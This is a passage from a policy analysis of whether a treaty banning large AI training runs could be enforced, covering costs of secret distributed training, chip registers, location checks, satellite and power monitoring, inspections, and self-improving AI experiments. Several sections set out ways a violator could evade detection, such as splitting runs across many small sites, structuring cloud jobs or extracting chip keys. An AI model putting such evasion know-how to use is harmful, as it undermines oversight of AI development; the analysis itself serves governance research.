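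Rahman's cost estimates cover only hardware. He roughly doubles the price of the chips to allow for servers and networking, but leaves out electricity, buildings, staff and the cost of secrecy. At 10²⁵ FLOP, he estimates that a distributed run costs about three times as much as one at a single site.

If the sites' connections ran at only 10 megabits a second, the 10²⁵ run would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. Rahman still rejects capping Internet speeds, because the authorities would have to cap ordinary households too.

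### What the money would buy

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. By Rahman's measure, a secret project with $3.8 billion of hardware would match GPT-4's training compute and reach about a third of GPT-5's. Sevilla's comparison between decentralised runs and Grok 4 implies that Grok 4 took around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 14 times as much as the secret project would use.

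Rahman's own figures don't support his conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" for the frontier of 2025, let alone for later models. His conclusion is partly defensible because developers often choose a model smaller than the ideal size to make it cheaper to run, so his size penalty is too harsh when the mismatch is modest. But the mismatch is not modest in his largest case, where the model is trained on 51 times as much text as would suit its size. A project could also use newer methods to do better than GPT-4 with the same computing, but so could everyone else before the ban began.

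The smallest case is alarming for MIRI because many companies and some individuals could afford $1.6 million. But the run alone would gain them very little, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and today's methods would probably be worse than models anyone can download for free. MIRI deliberately set its limit well below the level it thinks dangerous, so crossing it would not necessarily cause a disaster. This cheap violation becomes serious if the developer also has much better algorithms, or uses the hardware to continue training a published model instead of starting from scratch.

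No one would pay these prices to escape the existing laws either. A company that spent $3.8 billion on scattered hardware to avoid SB 53 would avoid some reporting and possible fines of $1 million. Selling the resulting model would probably also raise questions about how the company had trained it. Rahman accepts that the extra costs make no economic sense at present, and that developers might pay them only if regulation became a real obstacle.

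### The limit on memory

In April 2026 MIRI changed its definition of a cluster in response to Rahman's work. The first version counted only how fast the chips could calculate. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the limit and still hold more than three times as much memory as sixteen H100s. The extra memory would let it train a larger model, which reduces the size penalty. The new version also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in sixteen H100s.

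MIRI said that this "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a leading model and forces the developer to use five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, from the following month, repeats the fivefold figure but puts the cost increase at roughly 50% for a 10²⁵ run. That would raise the cost from $31 million to about $46 million, which would do little to stop a developer who already had $31 million. The additional sites matter more because each one needs equipment and maintenance, and more people have to know about the project.

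The amendment also doesn't affect the cheapest violation, Rahman's $1.6 million case, which already keeps within 1,280 gigabytes at each site. The $3.8 billion case does too. MIRI has therefore made the middle of the range more expensive without raising the cost of breaking its own 10²⁴ limit. The post overstates the effect of the change by saying it closes the loophole. Rahman says more carefully that it makes evasion expensive and complicated, and he recommends combining it with other measures.

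Those measures would also work less well in the smallest case than MIRI's post suggests. In the post's scenario, technicians visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might inform the authorities. Even the largest case in Rahman's paper needs fewer sites, and a few people who trusted each other could run a $1.6 million project.

### How much rests on extrapolation

Nobody has completed any of these runs under the conditions Rahman describes. The closest is Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and its participants probably had much faster connections. The smallest case is about twice that size, but the 10²⁵ run is about 20 times as large and the 10²⁶ run about 200 times.

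The evidence for the individual losses is more limited. Researchers measured them on models of up to 16 billion parameters, with no more than 16 copies training at once. Rahman extends the results to models at least ten times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. He says he usually assumes worse performance beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B did perform better than his original settings predicted. But for very large runs, a more pessimistic estimate of the loss from splitting a model between sites would alone cut the run's estimated value by about half.

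Rahman also warns that the size penalty could be lower or higher than the formula predicts at larger scales, because the formula comes from training runs of up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

He also gives the developer unlimited text of good quality. He describes the amount needed at the upper end as tens of trillions of tokens, already more than developers have managed to collect from the open web. The standard rule of thumb gives a much larger figure for his biggest case, which trains a model of 180 billion parameters:

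2.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 180 billion) = about 235 trillion tokens

A developer without that much text would have to repeat some of it, and the model would learn less from each repetition. This is a strong reason to doubt the $3.8 billion case, or at least to treat its value of 2.1 × 10²⁵ as optimistic. It hardly affects the $1.6 million case, which needs only about three trillion tokens.

A developer could probably cross 10²⁴ FLOP on unregistered hardware for a few million dollars. This finding is the most damaging to MIRI's draft and also the best supported. There is much less evidence that anyone could secretly reach the frontier on unregistered hardware.

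### Are thresholds already failing?

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thought in 2024 that compute thresholds were failing even when nobody was trying to evade them. As computing gets cheaper, he writes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, and legislators have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to get more capability from the same computing, so the higher threshold misses models as capable as those the law was meant to cover. Eighteen months after GPT-4 appeared, he writes, models with only eight billion parameters matched it on important tests.

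He added that OpenAI's o1 models improved by using more computing on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover. He thought two of them would probably have escaped SB 1047, a California bill the governor had just vetoed. Decentralised training adds a further problem, because people who want to avoid checks can use the threshold to work out exactly how small to make each piece of a run.

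This is a good argument against a fixed threshold in a law meant to last, but a weaker one against a ban, since MIRI does not want to exempt small companies that approach the frontier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accepts Ball's premise that better algorithms and hardware make dangerous AI easier to train, and cites this as the reason for restricting research as well. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could also change the limits immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require both the United States and China to agree.

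But the limits can't keep falling forever. If methods improved by 50% a year despite the ban, as Rahman assumes, the FLOP needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in less than six years, and the cluster limit would have to fall from sixteen H100s to fewer than two to give the same protection. MIRI's thresholds can therefore last for decades only if the ban on research works much better than Rahman expects.

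Ball doubted that anyone would train a leading model on millions of home computers. He worried that some developer might hide its training runs, though he didn't expect this of the large companies. The magazine Transformer gives reasons to think that such a developer would struggle. Only about a dozen companies owned enough computing for a leading model, even counting all their sites together, so governments had a short list to watch. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Building many small data centres would cost millions or billions of dollars.

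The argument in Transformer's article also depended on the sites being too large to hide and needing conspicuous new fibre-optic cables. Rahman's results undermine both points, because his sites are small and use home-grade connections. Transformer itself warned that monitoring might become harder with a shift to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that is easier to spread across sites.

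The argument about ownership is stronger, at least for the largest runs. Rahman's $3.8 billion case needs about 75,000 chips, and very few organisations could buy that many without the sellers noticing. The $31 million case needs only about 540 chips. Many companies and most governments could afford that many, and monitoring the dozen largest owners would not reveal the purchase.

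## How hidden machines could be found

An authority looking for undeclared chips, whether 540 or 75,000, has an advantage because very few companies can make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. Huawei's chips come from a separate supply chain, but they made up only about 6% of the total in 2025.

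A few companies also own most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five largest chip designers had by then shipped about 20 million AI chips, with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of those H100-equivalents were running. The largest sites are too big to overlook. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts and contains the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s.

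That still leaves almost 6 million H100-equivalents with other owners. The stock is growing fast, so the later an agreement starts, the more chips its inspectors will have to find. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of everything the five designers had sold by the end of 2025.

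### Following chips from the factory

Leitl suggested tracking sales of computer clusters in 2002. The modern proposal is to track the chips themselves. Each chip would get an identity at the factory, and a register would record where it went until it was destroyed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares this to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material.

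A register tracks each chip individually, so it doesn't depend on how many an illegal project needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to keep working even if that number becomes small, because governments could always halt production at the few factories involved. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for leading chips in the next few years, because it would be far too large and complicated. The register protects less well against theft in transit, which becomes easier when a thief needs fewer chips. Its main gap is undeclared chips bought before it began.

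No such register exists yet, so researchers have to work from sales figures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced this way to the companies that own them. (These numbers seem to be H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.) Chinese companies own about 1.1 million of the rest, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that roughly a million chips may be unaccounted for.

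Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the figures, divides estimated sales among estimated buyers, using company disclosures and market analysts' work. It doesn't trace individual chips. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Rahman's largest case needs 75,000 chips, or 0.4% of the total, so that many could disappear without visibly changing these statistics.

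### The record of chip smuggling

The nearest thing to a practical test is the American ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China and nearly nine times the amount required in Rahman's largest case. These estimates cover only hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal.

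The trade in banned chips was not especially well hidden. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 advertisements for them. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which banned chips probably reached Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

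Ansari cites an assessment by Belfield, who also writes about controlling AI hardware, that such diversion was "relatively small and insignificant". That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, since even the low end of its range is almost four times what Rahman's largest case needs.

But smuggling was easier under the export ban than it would be under a treaty. The United States restricted sales but kept no register to track chips after they were sold. It also had no inspectors in China, whose government had little reason to stop the imports. A treaty that China had signed would remove both weaknesses. The smuggling is better evidence of how quickly outsiders notice hidden chips than of how easily a treaty could be evaded. Researchers pieced much of it together from indictments, advertisements and customs data after the chips had arrived, and a two-year training run might finish before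 anyone found similar evidence of it.

### Chips that report their location

A chip could also help the authorities locate it. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. If the signals travel at the speed of light in glass fibre, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

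Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could run the check. Scher and Thiergart say the secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can send replies from somewhere else.

The location check works for a single chip, so it is useful against small projects. It would identify the chip's region but not its building, and it would not show what the chip was doing. If a registered chip stopped replying, inspectors would know which owner to visit, but they would learn nothing about chips that were never registered.

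### Satellites and electricity meters

If inspectors don't know who has the chips, they can look for the buildings that house them. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the building must remove. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what an observer could see for buildings of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
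| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost half of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual from above. A site with 1,000 chips would have no cooling towers. Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, would use about as much electricity as 13 households.

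Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

Outsiders have already found many large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026, covering an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The version that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered only 15%. Epoch AI says that it usually starts its search with company announcements, news reports or social media posts, then gets details from satellite pictures and building permits. A secret project would not announce itself, so the list shows what a small research team can learn about companies that aren't hiding.

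Electricity records could reveal a site that looks normal from above. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

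A steady load doesn't prove that a site is training AI, either. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too, and power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms. The method also depends on the local electricity company's cooperation, which a government breaking the agreement could prevent.

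### Cloud records and network traffic

For billing and maintenance, cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Ansari rates such records as usable now. Software can also estimate from power and network use whether a job is AI training. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade detection.

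Even 95% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when violations are rare. If one job in a thousand were illegal and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the others, inspectors would get about 50 false alarms for every real case.

Cloud records don't cover machines that people own themselves. Splitting a training run among several cloud companies, known as compute structuring, can also hide the run from each of them. A run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could in theory appear as 58 unrelated jobs of 10²² each. To catch this, cloud companies would have to share their data, as Transformer suggests, and verify their customers' identities. A 2023 US order directed them to verify the identities of foreign customers, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

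Network traffic is a poor way to find a single hidden data centre, because the constant exchange between its chips stays inside the building. A training run spread over many sites is more visible because it has to use outside connections. But modern methods exchange data between sites rarely, about once every 38 minutes in INTELLECT-1's case, and Ansari cites a judgement that operators could probably disguise the traffic pattern.

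Leitl proposed using traffic analysis to find worms, which are easier to detect than training runs because a worm contacts thousands of machines it has never contacted before. The machines in a training run keep contacting the same few others. That pattern is hard to notice among other traffic, but once inspectors have found one site, its regular contacts might lead them to the rest. MIRI expects inspections to work partly in this way, though it accepts that a careful operator could make the links harder to follow.

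The authorities could restrict traffic from chips they already know about instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, since answers are short pieces of text, but they couldn't exchange training updates with other sites. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods, and it would need only minor changes to existing technology. However, every improvement in compression weakens it, because the connection has to be slow enough to block the compressed updates.

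### Inspectors, informers and spies

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that the other side did not choose. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, and it works on a site of any size because inspectors can count the chips once they are inside. The difficulty is choosing which sites to inspect. At 16 chips per site, Rahman's largest case would occupy about 4,700 sites. If these were scattered at random among five million commercial buildings, inspectors would have to visit about 1,000 buildings on average to find the first. The 540-chip case would need only about 34 sites, and finding one would take well over 100,000 visits on average. Random inspections could therefore work against the large project, but inspectors would need a tip-off to find the smaller one.

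Someone involved might report a hidden machine. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective, and point out that these methods have a strong precedent and can check almost any kind of claim. MIRI's draft would protect and reward researchers who report secret projects.

The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know:

chance that someone reports = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

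Here n is the number of people and p is the chance that any one of them reports the project. If p is 1%, a project with ten people has about a 10% chance of exposure, one with a hundred has a 63% chance, and one with a thousand is almost certain to be exposed. The formula assumes that people decide independently. A government that threatens its staff, or a group of close friends, could face a much lower chance of exposure, but a project with thousands of sites would struggle to recruit only close friends.

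Intelligence services could intercept communications, recruit agents and watch where AI researchers go to work. They could also place instruments near a suspected site to pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals. These instruments can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but they aren't useful for searching a whole country. Public research can't establish how small a project the services would find, because the services don't publish what they can do. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the services may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect, so their own conclusions could be too pessimistic.

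### The breakdown point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing people from using known chips to break the rules, bringing all new chips under control, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. If the authorities control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement, because nobody can add to the hidden stock afterwards.

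They then compare eight proposals: MIRI's draft, the Compute Pause Button, *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path*, Scher and Thiergart's report, and three other studies of verification. By their count, all eight include ways to control known chips, but the Compute Pause Button and *Keep the Future Human* include no method for finding hidden ones.

The two researchers estimate that detecting a computing site becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. If the owner is hiding it, the researchers can't rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

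This number comes from a single test of one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A better program might find sites that small. The figure also covers only specialised AI chips, and assumes that governments and companies raise no legal or commercial obstacles.

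Most importantly, it applies to a single site. The summary that accompanies the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, says that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That conclusion follows only if the whole run takes place at one site.

In Rahman's simulation, a run at 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 540 chips, far below the breakdown point, so by this rule nobody could reliably find it. A run at 10²⁶ needs about 75,000 chips, more than seven times the breakdown point, so the rule implies that the authorities would catch it. But each of its sites would be about 600 times too small for the satellite method. If the authorities did catch it, it would probably be because someone noticed the purchase of 75,000 chips or one of the many people involved talked. Both are likely enough to make the project very risky, but neither has anything to do with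 the breakdown point of 10,000 chips.

Nobody has published an equivalent breakdown point for a run spread over many sites. It would depend on how many chips a buyer can divert and how many people can keep a secret. The smuggling record suggests that a buyer can divert many chips.

### Which tools exist today

Ansari assesses 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and sorts them by how ready they are. Those available now are mostly administrative, such as cloud records, export controls, analysis of trade data, rough monitoring of electricity use, and physical inspection. Software-based location checks and a chip register need engineering work but no new science.

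The methods that would help a treaty most don't exist yet. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its operations. Another is a mathematical record of a training run, which an inspector could check by repeating parts of the run. A third is a licence without which a chip would switch itself off. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, China is trying to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, fewer of the world's chips will come from factories that other governments can influence.

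A determined government could defeat any of these devices by taking chips apart in a laboratory. Ansari argues that this is a limited threat because doing it to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. The devices need only show clear signs of interference, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. The more serious danger is that a government could compromise a whole production run by tampering with the design or the factory.

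Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they are more optimistic about starting without them. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras can often replace the missing technology. They also think a secure monitoring device could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Early enforcement therefore depends on how much access governments will grant, and accepting foreign inspectors permanently on site would be a large concession.

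Almost all of this technology is for chips the authorities have already found. A perfect meter inside every registered chip would make cheating very hard in a declared data centre but have no effect on a rack of older chips in a warehouse.

### Chips already sold, and graphics cards

The older chips are therefore a separate problem. MIRI expects the parties to find and track a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement begins, leaving little for a violator to hide. Five companies own most of these chips, so a high percentage is realistic. But if owners declared 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would remain undeclared, and at 99.9%, 20,000 would. To leave fewer than the 540 in Rahman's middle case, owners would have to declare more than 99.997%, which no inspection system is likely to achieve.

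Most of the undeclared chips would probably belong to small companies and universities that had lost track of them or ignored the paperwork, rather than to a single violator. Anyone who tried to buy them up would risk attracting attention.

The hidden stock would also shrink as chips wore out, if nobody could add new ones. But the chips that still worked would stay useful for longer than chips do now. According to Epoch AI, developers typically stop using a chip for leading models about four years after its release, because better ones have replaced it. If a moratorium also halted progress in chips, a working eight-year-old H100 would be as useful for breaking the rules as when it was new.

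Consumer graphics cards are harder still to find, because people buy them for games and no one records who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out and say that further research is needed on whether they could be used to break an agreement. Pluralis-8B, which passed the level where MIRI's draft requires approval, suggests that they could, at least at the lower limits. Most of its 330 machines had consumer cards, and at the rate they achieved, roughly 700 machines would reach the draft's 10²⁴ threshold for a ban in two years. A model as small as Pluralis-8B would need about 19 trillion tokens of text to use that much computing, so it would be much less capable than the total suggests.

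Of the eight proposals, only MIRI's draft would extend export controls to chips that aren't made for AI. Those controls would apply to future sales abroad and would not affect cards already in people's homes.

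## Self-improvement experiments that need few machines

Even a complete register of chips would not reveal an experiment that runs on a single chip. Three recent kinds of self-improvement experiment need little or no special hardware, and people have run all three openly.

### Agents that speed up training code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a program called autoresearch. It gives an AI agent 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for a fixed time and checks a single score. It keeps the change if the score improves, then tries another. In *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Tan says the program runs about 100 experiments a night on one chip, at roughly five minutes each.

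Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that in a longer session the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports 276 experiments and 29 improvements for a two-day run, with the same 11% gain.

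One H100 running eight-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in two days. That is about a sixtieth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft would require approval for a training run, and even eight H100s would stay well below it in the same time.

Kahn points out that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. Karpathy expects the leading companies to adopt the method but accepts that their training code is far more complex. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that some gains from one session failed to reappear in the next. Scoring hundreds of experiments on the same data can produce changes that suit that data without making the model better.

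Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that tune AI models automatically, often by random variation or evolution. He replied that his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and search the Internet.

Other people quickly spread the loop over many machines. VentureBeat reports that Varun Mathur, who runs Hyperspace AI, put it on a peer-to-peer network, where 35 agents ran 333 experiments in one night. Some agents ran on H100s and others on only ordinary processors. Austin Baggio and his colleagues built autoresearch@home, which any agent on the Internet can join. According to the project's announcement on HN Showcase, each agent tests a change on its owner's graphics card and publishes the result, and every new best result becomes the starting point for all the others. The project grew from 13 agents to more than 80 in four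 days and completed over 2,000 experiments, according to BestHub.

In 2000, Leitl asked governments to outlaw "AI@home" projects, and this is very nearly one. The machines exchange short pieces of code and scores instead of gradients, so slow connections barely affect it, and Rogers's objection to running an AI across the Internet does not apply. But 2,000 short experiments on a tiny model are weak evidence of progress on a large one.

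### Automated search for better algorithms

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve looks for better programs of almost any kind. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an automatic test that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes, and the system builds on the versions that score best. This is an evolutionary algorithm like those Leitl wanted to lock up, except that the changes come from language models rather than chance.

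Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important operation in training Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a small example of an AI system helping to make its successor. Saving 1% of a very large training run is worth a lot of money, but it would take about 110 such savings to make training three times faster.

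People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other experts who spent many months working out how to state their problems so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in errors between a simple design and the best design. The researchers had to start with a small run, find out why its results were worse on fresh data, and fix the set-up before trying a larger run.

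The hardware a search needs depends mostly on what it has to test. Checking whether a piece of code runs faster may take seconds on one chip, while checking whether a training method works for large models means training a large model. A ban on large runs would therefore block only some of these searches. Anyone can try the searches that need little hardware, because open-source systems of the same type are available. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve among them.

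### Agents that rewrite their own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the old idea of a program that rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's original design required a proof for each change, which is impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The experiment started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. Another model read the records of that agent's failures and suggested an improvement, which the agent wrote into its own code. About half of the new versions could still edit code, and these joined the archive.

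After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, up from 20%. When the original agent did all the rewriting, the best score was 39%, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents. When each version could build only on the latest one, without an archive, the score reached just 23%. These comparisons are tentative because Zhang and colleagues checked how much results varied between runs only on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark.

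The changes were sensible but modest. The agent learned to view selected lines, replace part of a file and try again if it had changed only the tests. It also learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Its score was roughly level with the 51% that a leading open-source agent designed by people achieved on the same problems.

Some improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model used during the search, they raised the score from 19% to 59.5%. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained only about one percentage point with a different model. Zhang and colleagues call both results evidence that the improvements generalise, though the second is weak evidence.

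The whole run took about two weeks and cost $22,000, mostly in fees for commercial models. Zhang and colleagues needed no AI chips of their own, so a chip inspector would have found nothing at their laboratory. Because they did no training, the models' parameters stayed fixed. The agent could make better use of its model but could not make the model more capable. The researchers left rewriting the training code for future work because it would need so much computing.

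Researchers have since removed other restrictions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing which agents to modify were fixed. The 2026 system Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

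### How much AI research AI already does

These experiments are small compared with the AI companies' internal work. Anthropic's speed test, in which Claude Mythos Preview made training code about 52 times faster, measures the same skill as autoresearch. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

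That is a large increase in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law.

Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they fit the pattern of the other experiments. Autoresearch, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine all had an automatic score to improve, whereas open-ended research requires someone to decide what is worth measuring.

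### Can software keep improving on the same hardware?

If AI systems could do all the research, they might improve themselves without any more chips. Better software would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Eth and Davidson analysed this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their argument depends on a quantity called r, the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simplest version of the model:

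time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is 1.5, because each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before, and slows down if r is 0.7, because each takes about a third longer. Eth and Davidson thought r could well be above one, but the data are poor.

The formula assumes that more researchers mean faster research, even without more chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily make up for a lack of computing. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, they couldn't, so a shortage of chips would hold back research however many AI researchers there were. Which result applies depends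 on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

Davidson argued in a separate 2025 essay that researchers short of chips may be able to manage with smaller, more carefully chosen experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against relying on small experiments. Previous research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, where these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefits grow with model size, above all the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

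This suggests that someone confined to small models would see much less progress than the headline rates imply. Small laboratories may still make large discoveries. The inventors of the transformer trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days in 2017. They found the idea using one machine, although others needed far larger machines to show how much it was worth.

More recent work has not resolved the dispute. Scher (2026) argues that many ideas fail when researchers try them at scale, and expects large experiments to remain important. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that models able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress just by running, without any large training run.

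A moratorium would make the shortage of chips worse. A secret laboratory with sixteen H100s would have to split them between its experiments and its AI researchers, unless it rented the AI researchers from a company. Limiting chips also limits research if large experiments are essential, but if small ones are enough, a few capable AI researchers on hidden chips could undermine the limits on everyone else.

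### How better algorithms erode a threshold

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then:

FLOP needed after t years = FLOP needed today ÷ gᵗ

The table applies this to a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level where MIRI's ban on new models begins. The times assume sixteen H100s that use eight-bit numbers and do useful work half the time. The last column shows when the same result would need less than 10²² FLOP, an amount anyone could use without approval.

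| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after five years | Time on sixteen H100s | Years until below 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12-fold | 5.7 × 10²³ | 14 months | 41 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3 months | 11 |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | Less than a second | 1.1 |

MIRI uses a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given AI capability fall threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The highest rate can't have held for long. If it had, someone could now match GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, with about three and a half hours on one H100, and nobody is known to have come close. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that even the threefold trend may be too fast for small models. But progress can come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer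 alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The two slowest rates show what a ban on research might achieve. Rahman assumed that efficiency would still rise by 50% a year under a moratorium. Scher guessed that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10% of its former level, which implies slower progress. If effort fell to a tenth and progress fell in proportion, one year's gains would take ten years, and efficiency would rise by about 12% a year. MIRI's threshold would then last for decades instead of four years. But Scher's guess is about human effort, so it could be far too low if AI systems can do the research.

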